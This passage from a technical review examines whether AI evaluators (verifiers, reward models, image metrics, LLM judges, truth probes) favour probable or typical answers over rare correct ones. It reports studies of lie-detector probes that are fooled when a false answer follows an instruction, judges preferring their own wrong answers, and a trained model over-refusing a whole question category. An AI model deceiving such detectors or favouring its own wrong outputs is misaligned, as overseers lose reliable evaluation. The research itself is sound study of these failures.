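Developers also use learned verifiers to score solutions while a model is still writing them. In step-level beam search, a generator writes several possible first steps, a verifier scores them, and only the highest-scoring few are kept. The generator then writes several next steps for each of those, and the process repeats. A verifier that underrates an uncommon first step can therefore eliminate a correct solution before the generator has finished writing it.

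Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this method with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes each complete solution independently. The verifiers they trained were process reward models, which score each step, and outcome value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The generators and verifiers were versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B.

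They measure coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on each of the five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark.

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
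| | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The verifier helped when there was only one finished solution. With 32, search did worse than repeated sampling at every difficulty level, even though it wrote eight candidate steps for every solution it kept. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook search that used the outcome value model at four solutions. The gap was wider when the verifier's training data excluded the difficulty level being tested. On level 5 problems, search's deficit grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

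To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches that had failed. They called a partial solution valid if the generator could complete it correctly in at least one of several attempts. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the outcome value model as the verifier, the generator had produced valid partial solutions at some step and the verifier had kept none of them. This happened most often when only a small share of the partial solutions were valid.

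An unbiased verifier would also produce that last result, so it does not by itself show a bias against rare successes. In these searches, the verifier kept 8 of 64 candidates. If only one candidate is valid, a random choice of 8 will miss it 87.5% of the time, but if 16 are valid, it will miss them all only about 9% of the time.

An attempted remedy provides better evidence that something was wrong with the rankings. Yu, Li and Wang drew the survivors at random, with probabilities that depended on the verifier's scores and a temperature. At a temperature of 10, with scores between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring candidate is at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest-scoring one, so the choice is almost entirely random. Yet this kept at least one valid candidate more often than taking the top eight did, by 1.6 points on the easy GSM8K problems, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar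 difficulty levels.

A trained verifier can do worse than a near-random draw without scoring valid candidates below invalid ones on average. Its eight highest-scoring candidates may be variations on one idea, and if that idea is wrong, all eight fail. A random draw is more varied. The definition of "valid" is also generous. On MATH, each candidate got 16 attempts, so one that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time still has a 56% chance of counting as valid. A verifier that gave such a candidate a low score would be estimating its chance of success accurately.

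Yu, Li and Wang built each outcome value model from the generator whose steps it scored. If verifiers inherit a bias toward probable text from their base models, that bias should appear in this setup. But the study didn't compare the likelihoods of discarded and retained steps, so it can't show whether it did. The study also tested no verifiers above 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might do much better.

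### Proofs and algorithms that differ from the reference

None of these experiments focused on correct solutions that use unusual methods. There seems to be no published breakdown of graders' mistakes by how unusual a correct proof or algorithm is, though several datasets contain some of the data needed to produce one.

Some of Hadhoud and colleagues' programming explanations are correct but depart from the official solution. However, their language model disagreed with the expert on only four explanations, which is too few to estimate a rejection rate even if all four used a technique other than the official one.

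Expert-graded proofs are more promising. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used more than 500 hours of human labor to build Hard2Verify, a benchmark of solutions to difficult, open-ended math problems with each step labeled by people. Such labels make it possible to exclude solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To test for a bias against unusual proofs, someone would still have to identify the approach each proof takes and measure how often a generator uses it.

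Giving the grader a reference solution could help or hurt. A grader that can't prove the theorem might use the reference to recognize a false claim. But if the reference is Euclid's proof, the grader might mark Saidak's proof wrong for lacking the expected steps. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct usual proofs and 70% of correct unusual ones when it has a reference, but 85% and 80% without one. The reference would make it more accurate on the usual proofs and less accurate on the unusual ones. An experiment needs all four rates to detect this, because the overall score would still rise on a benchmark made up mostly of usual proofs.

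Graders that compare final answers with a reference are known to reject some correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) used language models to relabel responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% of the rejections were mistaken. The responses came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. About 40,000 of the 95,000 problems with rejections had at least one rejected response that was correct. The most common causes of mistaken rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation.

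Those are unusual forms of an answer, not unusual methods. A checker that uses only the final number can't penalize an unusual method, because every correct method gives the same number. So we can't infer from its mistakes how a grader would treat an unfamiliar proof.

### Rare proofs under an exact checker

Training may favor common proofs over rare ones even when the evaluator accepts every correct proof. He and colleagues trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, which checked each one. The model received a reward of 1 for a valid proof, however unusual, and 0 for an invalid one. The training still favored proofs that the model already tended to write.

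They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each theorem, the model writes 32 proofs, and the method compares each one's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes proofs with a positive A more probable and proofs with a negative A less probable. All valid proofs of a theorem get the same reward and therefore have the same A, so in principle training encourages a rare proof as much as a common one.

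He and colleagues checked this on the first 800 theorems by calculating the probability of each valid proof before and after training. The more probable a proof was at the start, the more likely training was to raise its probability, and training almost never raised the probability of the rarest valid proofs. The researchers suspect that this is caused by the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model. Length may also contribute, since their lowest-ranked proofs tend to be long.

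This matters most when a model gets many attempts. Suppose training multiplies p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by 1.2. If p starts at 1/2, the chance of success in one attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but at least one success in 512 attempts was already almost certain. If p starts at 1/512, the chance of success in one attempt hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Training therefore improves results over many attempts only if it makes the model's rare proofs more likely. He and colleagues' trained model was clearly better than the original with up to 16 attempts, but worse with very large numbers.

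Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives valid proofs more credit when they are rare:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

R is Lean's verdict, G is the number of proofs in the group, and the most probable proof has rank 0. In a group of 32, a valid proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable and 0.99 if it is the least probable. An invalid proof gets nothing. In a group of four where only the most and least probable proofs are valid, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.94. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves the least probable proof with about 1.6 times as much reinforcement as the most probable one.

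Another remedy is to make several passes over each batch of proofs. GRPO stops raising a proof's probability once it has increased by a set factor. Common proofs reach that limit first, so later passes act on the rare ones. He and colleagues tried both remedies and counted the training theorems that each version solved in 32 attempts. Each theorem appeared only once in training, so the model had not yet trained on it when it wrote those proofs.

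| Training | Passes per batch | Weight of KL penalty | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Extra passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| Extra passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best version solved 205 more theorems than standard training, but not all of that gain came from the new reward, because that version also had an extra pass and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. The fairest comparison is with the other version that made two passes, which solved only 57 fewer. But extra passes make training much slower, and the unlikeliness reward did slightly better without them. The reward also changed which proofs the model learned from. With the reward and two passes, training was more likely to raise the probability of rare proofs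 than of common ones.

The unlikeliness reward can penalize correct proofs of theorems that the model can already prove. If 31 of the 32 proofs are valid, the average reward is about 0.84, and the dozen or so most probable valid proofs earn less than that. Their A is negative, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. This may be why the versions with the unlikeliness reward did slightly worse when the model had only one or two attempts.

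## Rare facts and atypical cases against typical wrong answers

The most complete version of the test so far uses images rather than proofs. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) studies the evaluators that developers use to score how well an image matches a text prompt. Its benchmark, ProtoBias, pairs a correct image of something unusual with an image of something typical that has one detail wrong.

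Suppose the prompt T asks for a bird on a rock with exactly two pebbles in the foreground. The correct image, I_corr, shows a penguin and two pebbles. The other image, I_adv, shows a robin and three pebbles. The prompt is neutral, meaning that it says "bird" without naming a species, so the penguin and the robin fit it equally well and only the pebbles should matter. An evaluator M fails if

$$M(T, I_{\text{adv}}) \ge M(T, I_{\text{corr}})$$

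This is the same rule as for an inversion.

The benchmark covers three domains. Animals contrasts penguins and platypuses with robins and dogs, and Objects contrasts bean bags and golf carts with chairs and cars. In Demography, the prompt describes a person, such as a rich or uneducated one. The typical image follows a social stereotype, and the correct image goes against it. The typical image's mistake is always in another part of the scene, such as the number of books on a desk.

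### Checks on the images

Image generators often get counts and positions wrong, so Roy and colleagues had two vision-language models score every image from 1 to 10 against the description used to generate it. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if both models gave both images at least 8, which left 45,400 pairs. The models never compared the two images in a pair, so a preference for the more typical image in a direct comparison couldn't affect which pairs were kept.

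A person then rescored 900 images, half of which the models had accepted, and disagreed with the models on about 14%. The published rates imply that this person would have rejected about 12% of the accepted images overall and about 24% in Demography. Some apparent failures in that domain may therefore be labeling errors.

Visual quality doesn't explain the results. One automatic measure of quality averaged 76.3 for the correct images and 76.2 for the wrong ones, and a second measure was just as close. Six people compared the images in 900 pairs, with instructions not to favor an image for being common or attractive. Their judgments followed the prompts more closely than those of the widely used automatic evaluators.

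### Which evaluators preferred the typical image

In an earlier version of the study, people and evaluators scored the same 300 test cases. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, for the correct image and then for the typical wrong one.

| Evaluator | Animals | Demography | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.63, 0.74 | 0.56, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.51 |
| PickScore | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.36, 0.24 | 0.35, 0.29 |
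| VQAScore | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73, 0.26 | 0.56, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.33 |
| ProtoScore | 0.83, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.57 | 0.89, 0.54 |
| People | 0.89, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.17 | 0.84, 0.40 |

CLIPScore compares numerical representations of the image and the text. It gave the wrong image the higher average score in two of the three domains. PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, barely separated the animal images. VQAScore, which is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, went wrong on average only in Demography. GPT-5 was much better than any of these. (ProtoScore is Roy and colleagues' own evaluator.)

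GPT-5 still failed some cases, but mostly by giving both images the same score. It rated images from 1 to 4, so one point is a third of the converted scale. When it failed in Demography, the wrong image led by an average of only 0.048, so at least about six in seven of those failures were ties. In the other two domains, the average lead was zero. GPT-4o made worse mistakes. When it failed on animals, the wrong image led by an average of 0.417.

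Some of the failures may have nothing to do with typicality. An evaluator that couldn't count pebbles and ignored species would fail half the time. Guessing alone doesn't explain CLIPScore's averages for animals and people, because an evaluator that was guessing would give the two images about the same average. For evaluators that usually chose correctly, the remaining failures could come from poor counting. A useful control would be to compare an image of a robin and two pebbles with one of a robin and three.

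Roy and colleagues conclude that many evaluators fail specifically under neutral prompts, but their results tables include only neutral prompts. Naming the penguin in the prompt would provide a comparison, but an easy one, because the robin image would then be wrong in two ways. An evaluator that couldn't count could pass by recognizing the penguin.

ProtoBias also defines typicality by category, using psychological research on which members of a category people find most representative. An image generator asked for a bird probably draws robins more often than penguins, but Roy and colleagues didn't measure this. Their results are therefore good evidence that some evaluators favor typical images, but only indirect evidence that they favor probable ones. Generating a thousand images from each neutral prompt and counting the species would test whether the typical images are also the more probable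 ones.

### Training an evaluator on the hard pairs

ProtoScore is a small vision-language model that Roy and colleagues trained on ProtoBias pairs to score the correct image higher. As the table shows, it separated the two images in every domain, though by less than GPT-5 did. A later version was also much faster than GPT-5, taking 3.7 minutes to score 900 pairs, compared with 329 minutes.

Because the correct image in training is always the atypical one, a model could do well just by learning to prefer atypical images. Results on Winoground, a test of matching two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order, suggest that ProtoScore learned more than this. It got every match right in 64.2% of cases, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore and 7.8% for CLIPScore. However, the comparison doesn't include ProtoScore's base model, which may already have been good at the task.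 On another benchmark, ProtoScore agreed with human ratings slightly less often than VQAScore did, at 68.4% against 71.2%. A test where the robin is correct and the penguin is wrong would show directly whether ProtoScore had replaced a bias toward typical images with a bias toward atypical ones.

### Little-known facts and famous wrong answers

The equivalent test for text pairs a true but little-known answer with a familiar false one. For the country with the largest pyramid by volume, the true answer is "Mexico" and the familiar false one is "Egypt". Obscure facts are a good source of improbable answers. In an analysis of confident mistakes, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) ranked the possible first tokens of two small models' answers. The true answer ranked below 100th in 19.0% to 34.7% of cases for questions on obscure subjects, compared with under 8.3% for common subjects.

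A model that ranks the right answer so low may not know it, in which case "Egypt" is a sensible guess. The tester therefore has to check separately whether the evaluator knows each fact, for example by asking the question without offering any answers.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did both parts of this with language models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured how famous each option was by its Wikipedia page views, then kept the question and the right answer fixed while changing the three wrong answers. These are some of the accuracies on 874 questions that require combining several facts:

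| Model | Wrong answers less famous than the right one | Wrong answers chosen at random | Wrong answers more famous than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% | 55.4% |

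The small models did not do consistently better or worse with famous wrong answers than with obscure ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. The two larger models did about nine points worse with famous wrong answers, which is the better evidence that models are more likely to choose a wrong answer if it is famous.

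The paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence. In the condition with famous wrong answers, every wrong option was more famous than the right one, so even a model that guessed at random would have a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a famous option. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correlation was −0.89. The condition also makes a correction for fame look very effective. Abdallah and colleagues' correction raised Falcon 7B's accuracy from 26.5% to 76.2%, but always choosing the least famous option would have scored 100%.

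Their check for ignorance used five of the smaller models. On questions a model had already answered correctly without options, it chose the right option over the famous wrong ones only 52% of the time on average. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain that, but trouble with the multiple-choice format could. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.5% on the questions it had answered correctly without options and 33.6% on all of them, so knowing the answer apparently didn't help it pick the right letter. Showing that fame was the cause would require finding that models do better on the same questions when the wrong answers are obscure.

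Abdallah and colleagues report that when the wrong options were famous, about 29% of a model's errors were on questions it got right when the wrong options were obscure. A model guessing among four options would get 25% of those questions right, so the main evidence is still the drop in the larger models. Those models didn't take the test for ignorance, so some of the drop could come from questions where the model didn't know the answer and guessed the most familiar name.

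### When a judge rejects a true but obscure answer

No published work seems to report results for reward models on matched pairs of this kind. Research on LLM judges does show how much their verdicts depend on the information they have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges of factual claims with and without access to the evidence. The best judge without evidence had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and the worst judge with it had 0.775. A tester could run each pair with and without evidence. If a judge prefers "Egypt" until it is given an article about the Mexican pyramid, its error was probably just due to missing knowledge.

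A judge may also reject the evidence it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to grade against and found that the judges often didn't follow the new ones. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge already believed. If a judge still prefers "Egypt" when given the article, the cause could therefore be a mistaken belief rather than a bias toward likely text.

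Whatever the cause, a few such rejections in training can make a model refuse most questions of the same kind. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, a category that would include Bonn for West Germany. The trained model refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. When Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, refusals rose from 5% to 90%, so the verdicts were enough to cause the effect. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem.

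Yue and Vance also tried rewarding the model only for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. This worked as well as rewarding matches with the answer key and didn't lose the category. Rewarding common answers can therefore be harmless when training mainly teaches a model when to answer, but correct answers that the model rarely gives still go unrewarded.

### Truth probes

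Interpretability researchers dealt with a similar problem earlier with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe could appear to detect truth when it only detects likelihood.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) separated truth from probability by adding the word "not" to statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

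They also trained probes on text that had nothing to do with truth, where each passage ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes could tell true statements from false ones where the true statements tended to be likelier, but did worse than chance where the false ones did. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. This is good evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond likelihood, at least for simple statements.

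Later researchers have been more cautious. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, even though they generalize well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this directly. They showed Llama 3.3 70B a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. This made a wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one.

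In a second test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the probability that a probe scores a true answer above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the probe learned from | False answer more probable | False answer follows the instruction |
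|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some with "not" | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own mix | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first probe, which uses the kind of data that Marks and Tegmark introduced, made no errors due to likelihood. But it almost always scored the false answer higher when that answer followed the instruction. An evaluator can therefore pass a test for likelihood dependence and still measure something other than truth.

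The last probe had an advantage because its training data included questions where the model had been told to answer incorrectly, which made the false answer both more probable and more consistent with the instructions. A harder test used false answers that the model gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. When the true and false answers were both placed after the character's instructions, the last probe scored 0.976 and the best earlier probe scored 0.901.

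## Bias, inability or reasonable inference?

An evaluator could score Saidak's proof below the false argument about primes for three reasons. It might reward text for being predictable, which is the bias testers are looking for. It might be unable to follow the proof. Or it might be treating the proof's rarity as evidence against it, since a generator's rare answers tend to be wrong more often than its common ones. That inference would be reasonable, and an evaluator that ignored rarity could make more mistakes overall.

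### Why a good evaluator might reject rare answers

Suppose 80% of a generator's common answers are correct, but only 20% of its rare ones are. The evaluator has an imperfect check, such as rereading each step, which correct answers pass three times as often as wrong ones. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

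For a common answer, the odds start at 4 to 1 and rise to 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. For a rare answer, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. The evaluator should therefore believe the common answer and doubt the rare one, even though both passed the same check.

If 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones pass, these are the probabilities that an answer is correct:

| | Passes the check | Fails the check |
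|---|---|---|
| **Common answer** | 92% | 57% |
| **Rare answer** | 43% | 8% |

An evaluator whose probabilities are exactly right will accept every common answer and reject every rare one if it accepts only answers it rates above 50%. If half the answers are common, its verdicts are right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the check alone. But it rejects every rare correct answer, and the check alone would have accepted three-quarters of those. Its inversion rate is 100%, because even a common wrong answer that fails the check gets a probability of 57%, while a rare correct one gets 43% at most.

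A more decisive check removes the effect. If correct answers pass more than four times as often as wrong ones, and wrong answers fail more than four times as often as correct ones, a rare answer that passes gets a higher score than a common one that fails. When both ratios are 1,000 to 1, the rare answer gets 99.6% and the common one 0.4%. Reasonable inference can therefore explain an inversion only if the evaluator is unsure which answer is right.

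It also justifies only a limited discount. In this example, a common answer has 16 times the odds of a rare one with the same check result. An evaluator that used a factor of 100 would give likelihood too much weight. A tester can look for this by grouping answers with similar scores. If the rare answers in a group are correct more often than the common ones, the evaluator has marked the rare ones down too far. This works for reward models too, although their scores aren't probabilities.

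### Experiments that separate the explanations

A single low score fits all three explanations, but they predict different results when the tester changes something. The table shows what should happen to the score gap between a problem's usual correct answer and a rare correct one.

| Change | Bias | Inability | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply decisive evidence that both are correct | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |
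| Allow more reasoning before the verdict | Gap remains | Shrinks if the problem is within reach | Shrinks if the reasoning settles the question |
| Make rare answers correct more often | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Reword the rare answer more predictably, without making it clearer | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Remains if the rare method is what counts against it |

The evidence should be about the answer itself, such as the result of checking a formal version of Saidak's proof in Lean. A reference solution can be a poor substitute when many answers are acceptable, as with proofs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer. For news summaries, though, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.

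The judge also has to accept the evidence, which many judges didn't do in *Judging Against the Reference*. When the new reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3 30B lost 49 points, and a version that reasons at length lost 14. The experiment should therefore be more informative with a recent reasoning model. Judges also did worse when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Their typical mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference, so a simple preference for familiar names would probably have had the opposite effect.

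Asking an evaluator to solve the problem is only a rough test of its ability to judge answers. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judges' accuracy rose almost in proportion to their own success at solving problems. On hard math problems, it leveled off at about 65% (weighting right and wrong answers equally), even for judges that were better at solving them. Also, a judge that can give Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might still be unable to follow Saidak's.

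A more direct test is to have the evaluator compare Saidak's proof with a broken copy, such as one claiming that n and n + 2 never share a prime factor (2 and 4 do). The two are about equally improbable, so likelihood can't help the evaluator choose. If it consistently prefers the correct proof across several such errors, it can follow the proof. If it also ranks Euclid's proof above the false argument, it can see what is wrong with that argument. Inability would then be a poor explanation for scoring Saidak's proof below the false argument.

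Inability can also make an evaluator too lenient. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges marked nearly every step of difficult math solutions as correct. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. A judge like this would score most pairs as ties. Because the usual definition counts ties as inversions, the judge would appear to prefer fluent wrong answers when it was accepting almost everything.

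The best way to identify reasonable inference is to change how often rare answers are correct. A tester could train one verifier on the natural mix, in which 10 of every 50 rare answers are correct, and another on the same mix with 30 of every 40 wrong rare answers removed. Half of the remaining rare answers are correct, so a rare answer that passes the check now has a 75% chance of being correct, up from 43%. If the first verifier had learned to use rarity as evidence, the second should discount rare answers much less, whereas a discount inherited from the base model might hardly change. With an LLM judge, the tester could state in the prompt how often rare answers are correct.

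There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on reward models. Such an experiment would also show whether an evaluator adjusts when rare answers become more or less likely to be right. Even if discounting rare answers was reasonable in training, it is not reasonable with a generator whose rare answers are mostly right.

Comparing likelihoods from several models can help too. If five capable models usually give an answer that the evaluator would rarely write, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. If the tester tells the evaluator about this agreement, but the evaluator disregards it and penalizes the answer in line with its own probabilities, the penalty looks more like bias.

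Awuni and colleagues did part of this when they linked judges' preference for their own model families to the judges' likelihoods. But familiarity may have been the best evidence of quality each judge had, so the result doesn't rule out reasonable inference.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Research on self-preference has had to deal with the same problem, because a judge that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score to remove this difference in quality. Let δ be the amount by which the judge's answer is better than its rival's, and b the judge's bias, both in log-odds. The DBG score is the average over all prompts of

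$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

In practice, the DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from "gold" judgments, which are the majority verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For example, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, while Llama preferred Qwen's in only 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But the gold panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, which shows no sign of self-preference.

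The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs from two Llama models, so it is a usable but noisy standard. Like BiasScore, the DBG score does not detect a preference for predictable text if the judge and the standard share it.

The DBG score also doesn't separate bias from inability. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points when its answers were compared with Llama 3.1 70B's, and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that guesses gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, so it would score 41.7 if the panel gave them 8.3%. That is a plausible win rate against a model 140 times its size, so Qwen2.5 0.5B may have been guessing rather than favoring itself.

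The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that wording accounted for much of its apparent self-preference. However, the rewriting could also have made the weaker answers look better to the panel, which would lower the score even for a judge that was guessing. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to check that the meaning had survived, but this comparison could easily miss one changed fact.

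Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on math, general knowledge and programming. They used the problems on which exactly one of the two answers was correct to calculate two measures:

- **Legitimate self-preference:** when the judge chose its own answer, how often was that answer correct?
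- **Harmful self-preference:** when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, how often did it choose its own?

The harmful cases resemble the test described here, with the judge as the generator. The judge's own wrong answer is one it tends to write, while the correct answer came from another model and may be one the judge rarely gives.

On math, Qwen2.5 72B's legitimate self-preference was 97%, but its harmful self-preference was 86%. The two figures are related in the same way as the verdicts in the Bayesian example. A judge that always chose its own answer would score 100% on the harmful measure. It would also score very high on the legitimate one if it was nearly always the model that had solved the problem. A high legitimate figure is therefore mostly evidence that the model is good at math, and little evidence of how well it judges.

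The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is an average over the seven rivals. For the five weakest, the rate was 100%, probably on only a few problems each, because those models rarely solved anything Qwen had missed. Against GPT-4o, it was 53%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models tended to have more harmful self-preference, especially on math and general knowledge. This could be overconfidence, but it could also be a selection effect. A strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where a wrong answer is more convincing to any judge.

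More reasoning reduced harmful self-preference on math. When Qwen2.5 7B reasoned step by step before its verdict, the rate fell from 57% to 19%. For Qwen2.5 32B, it fell from 71% to 56%, and it was 35% for a related model trained to reason at length. Such large drops would be unexpected if the judges had a fixed preference for likely text. They are easier to explain if the judges had previously been guessing or relying on what seemed familiar instead of checking the answers properly.

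Roytburg and colleagues tested this further with their control, which replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. With the control, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to show more self-preference when they reasoned. The two results are compatible because reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers in general without making it treat its own wrong answers the same as other models'.

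The control also left some self-preference that inability can't easily explain. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B still favored its own wrong answers over the substitutes by 19 points (50 questions), and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 23 points (58 questions). The overall findings held when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Since the mistake was the same in both responses and only the writer differed, the remaining preference must come from the wording or the reasoning. Measuring each response's likelihood under the judge would show whether it favored the more predictable one.

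### When it matters that these answers are rare

The test is arguably unfair because evaluators seldom see answers like these. In the Bayesian example, rare correct answers make up only 10% of the total, and the evaluator that rejected them all was right more often than the check alone.

This is a good defense in routine grading, if the answers resemble those the evaluator learned from and the average matters more than any single verdict. A company estimating how many customer questions its chatbot answers correctly should probably use the evaluator that is right 80% of the time. A tester can allow for this by reporting both the inversion rate and how often such pairs occur in ordinary use. Even in routine grading, though, the evaluator would underrate a chatbot that often reached correct answers in unusual ways.

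The defense fails when someone is searching for new results, because the answer they want is likely to be rare. It may still be reasonable to give a rare answer a 43% probability of being correct, but not to discard it because of that probability. If a new proof is worth the effort of 100 checks, any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being correct is worth checking. That includes rare answers that failed the evaluator's first check, which still have an 8% chance of being correct. If the searcher can check only the highest-scoring candidates, common answers will fill the list unless the searcher reserves some places for rare ones.

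It also fails when developers optimize a generator against the evaluator. The 80% and 20% describe the generator before training, and training changes them. A common wrong answer that fails the check gets a reward of 0.57, while a rare correct one that passes gets 0.43. Training on these scores would make the wrong answer more common, so a smaller share of common answers might be correct, but the evaluator would still base its rewards on the old shares.

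*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured the harm from acting on a poorly informed judge's reports, although that judge erred because it lacked information, not because the answers were improbable. A model wrote answers that had to meet certain constraints, then revised them using the judge's reports. When the judge couldn't see the instructions, the share of constraints the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round lowered it more. Telling the model to revise without a report raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that saw neither.
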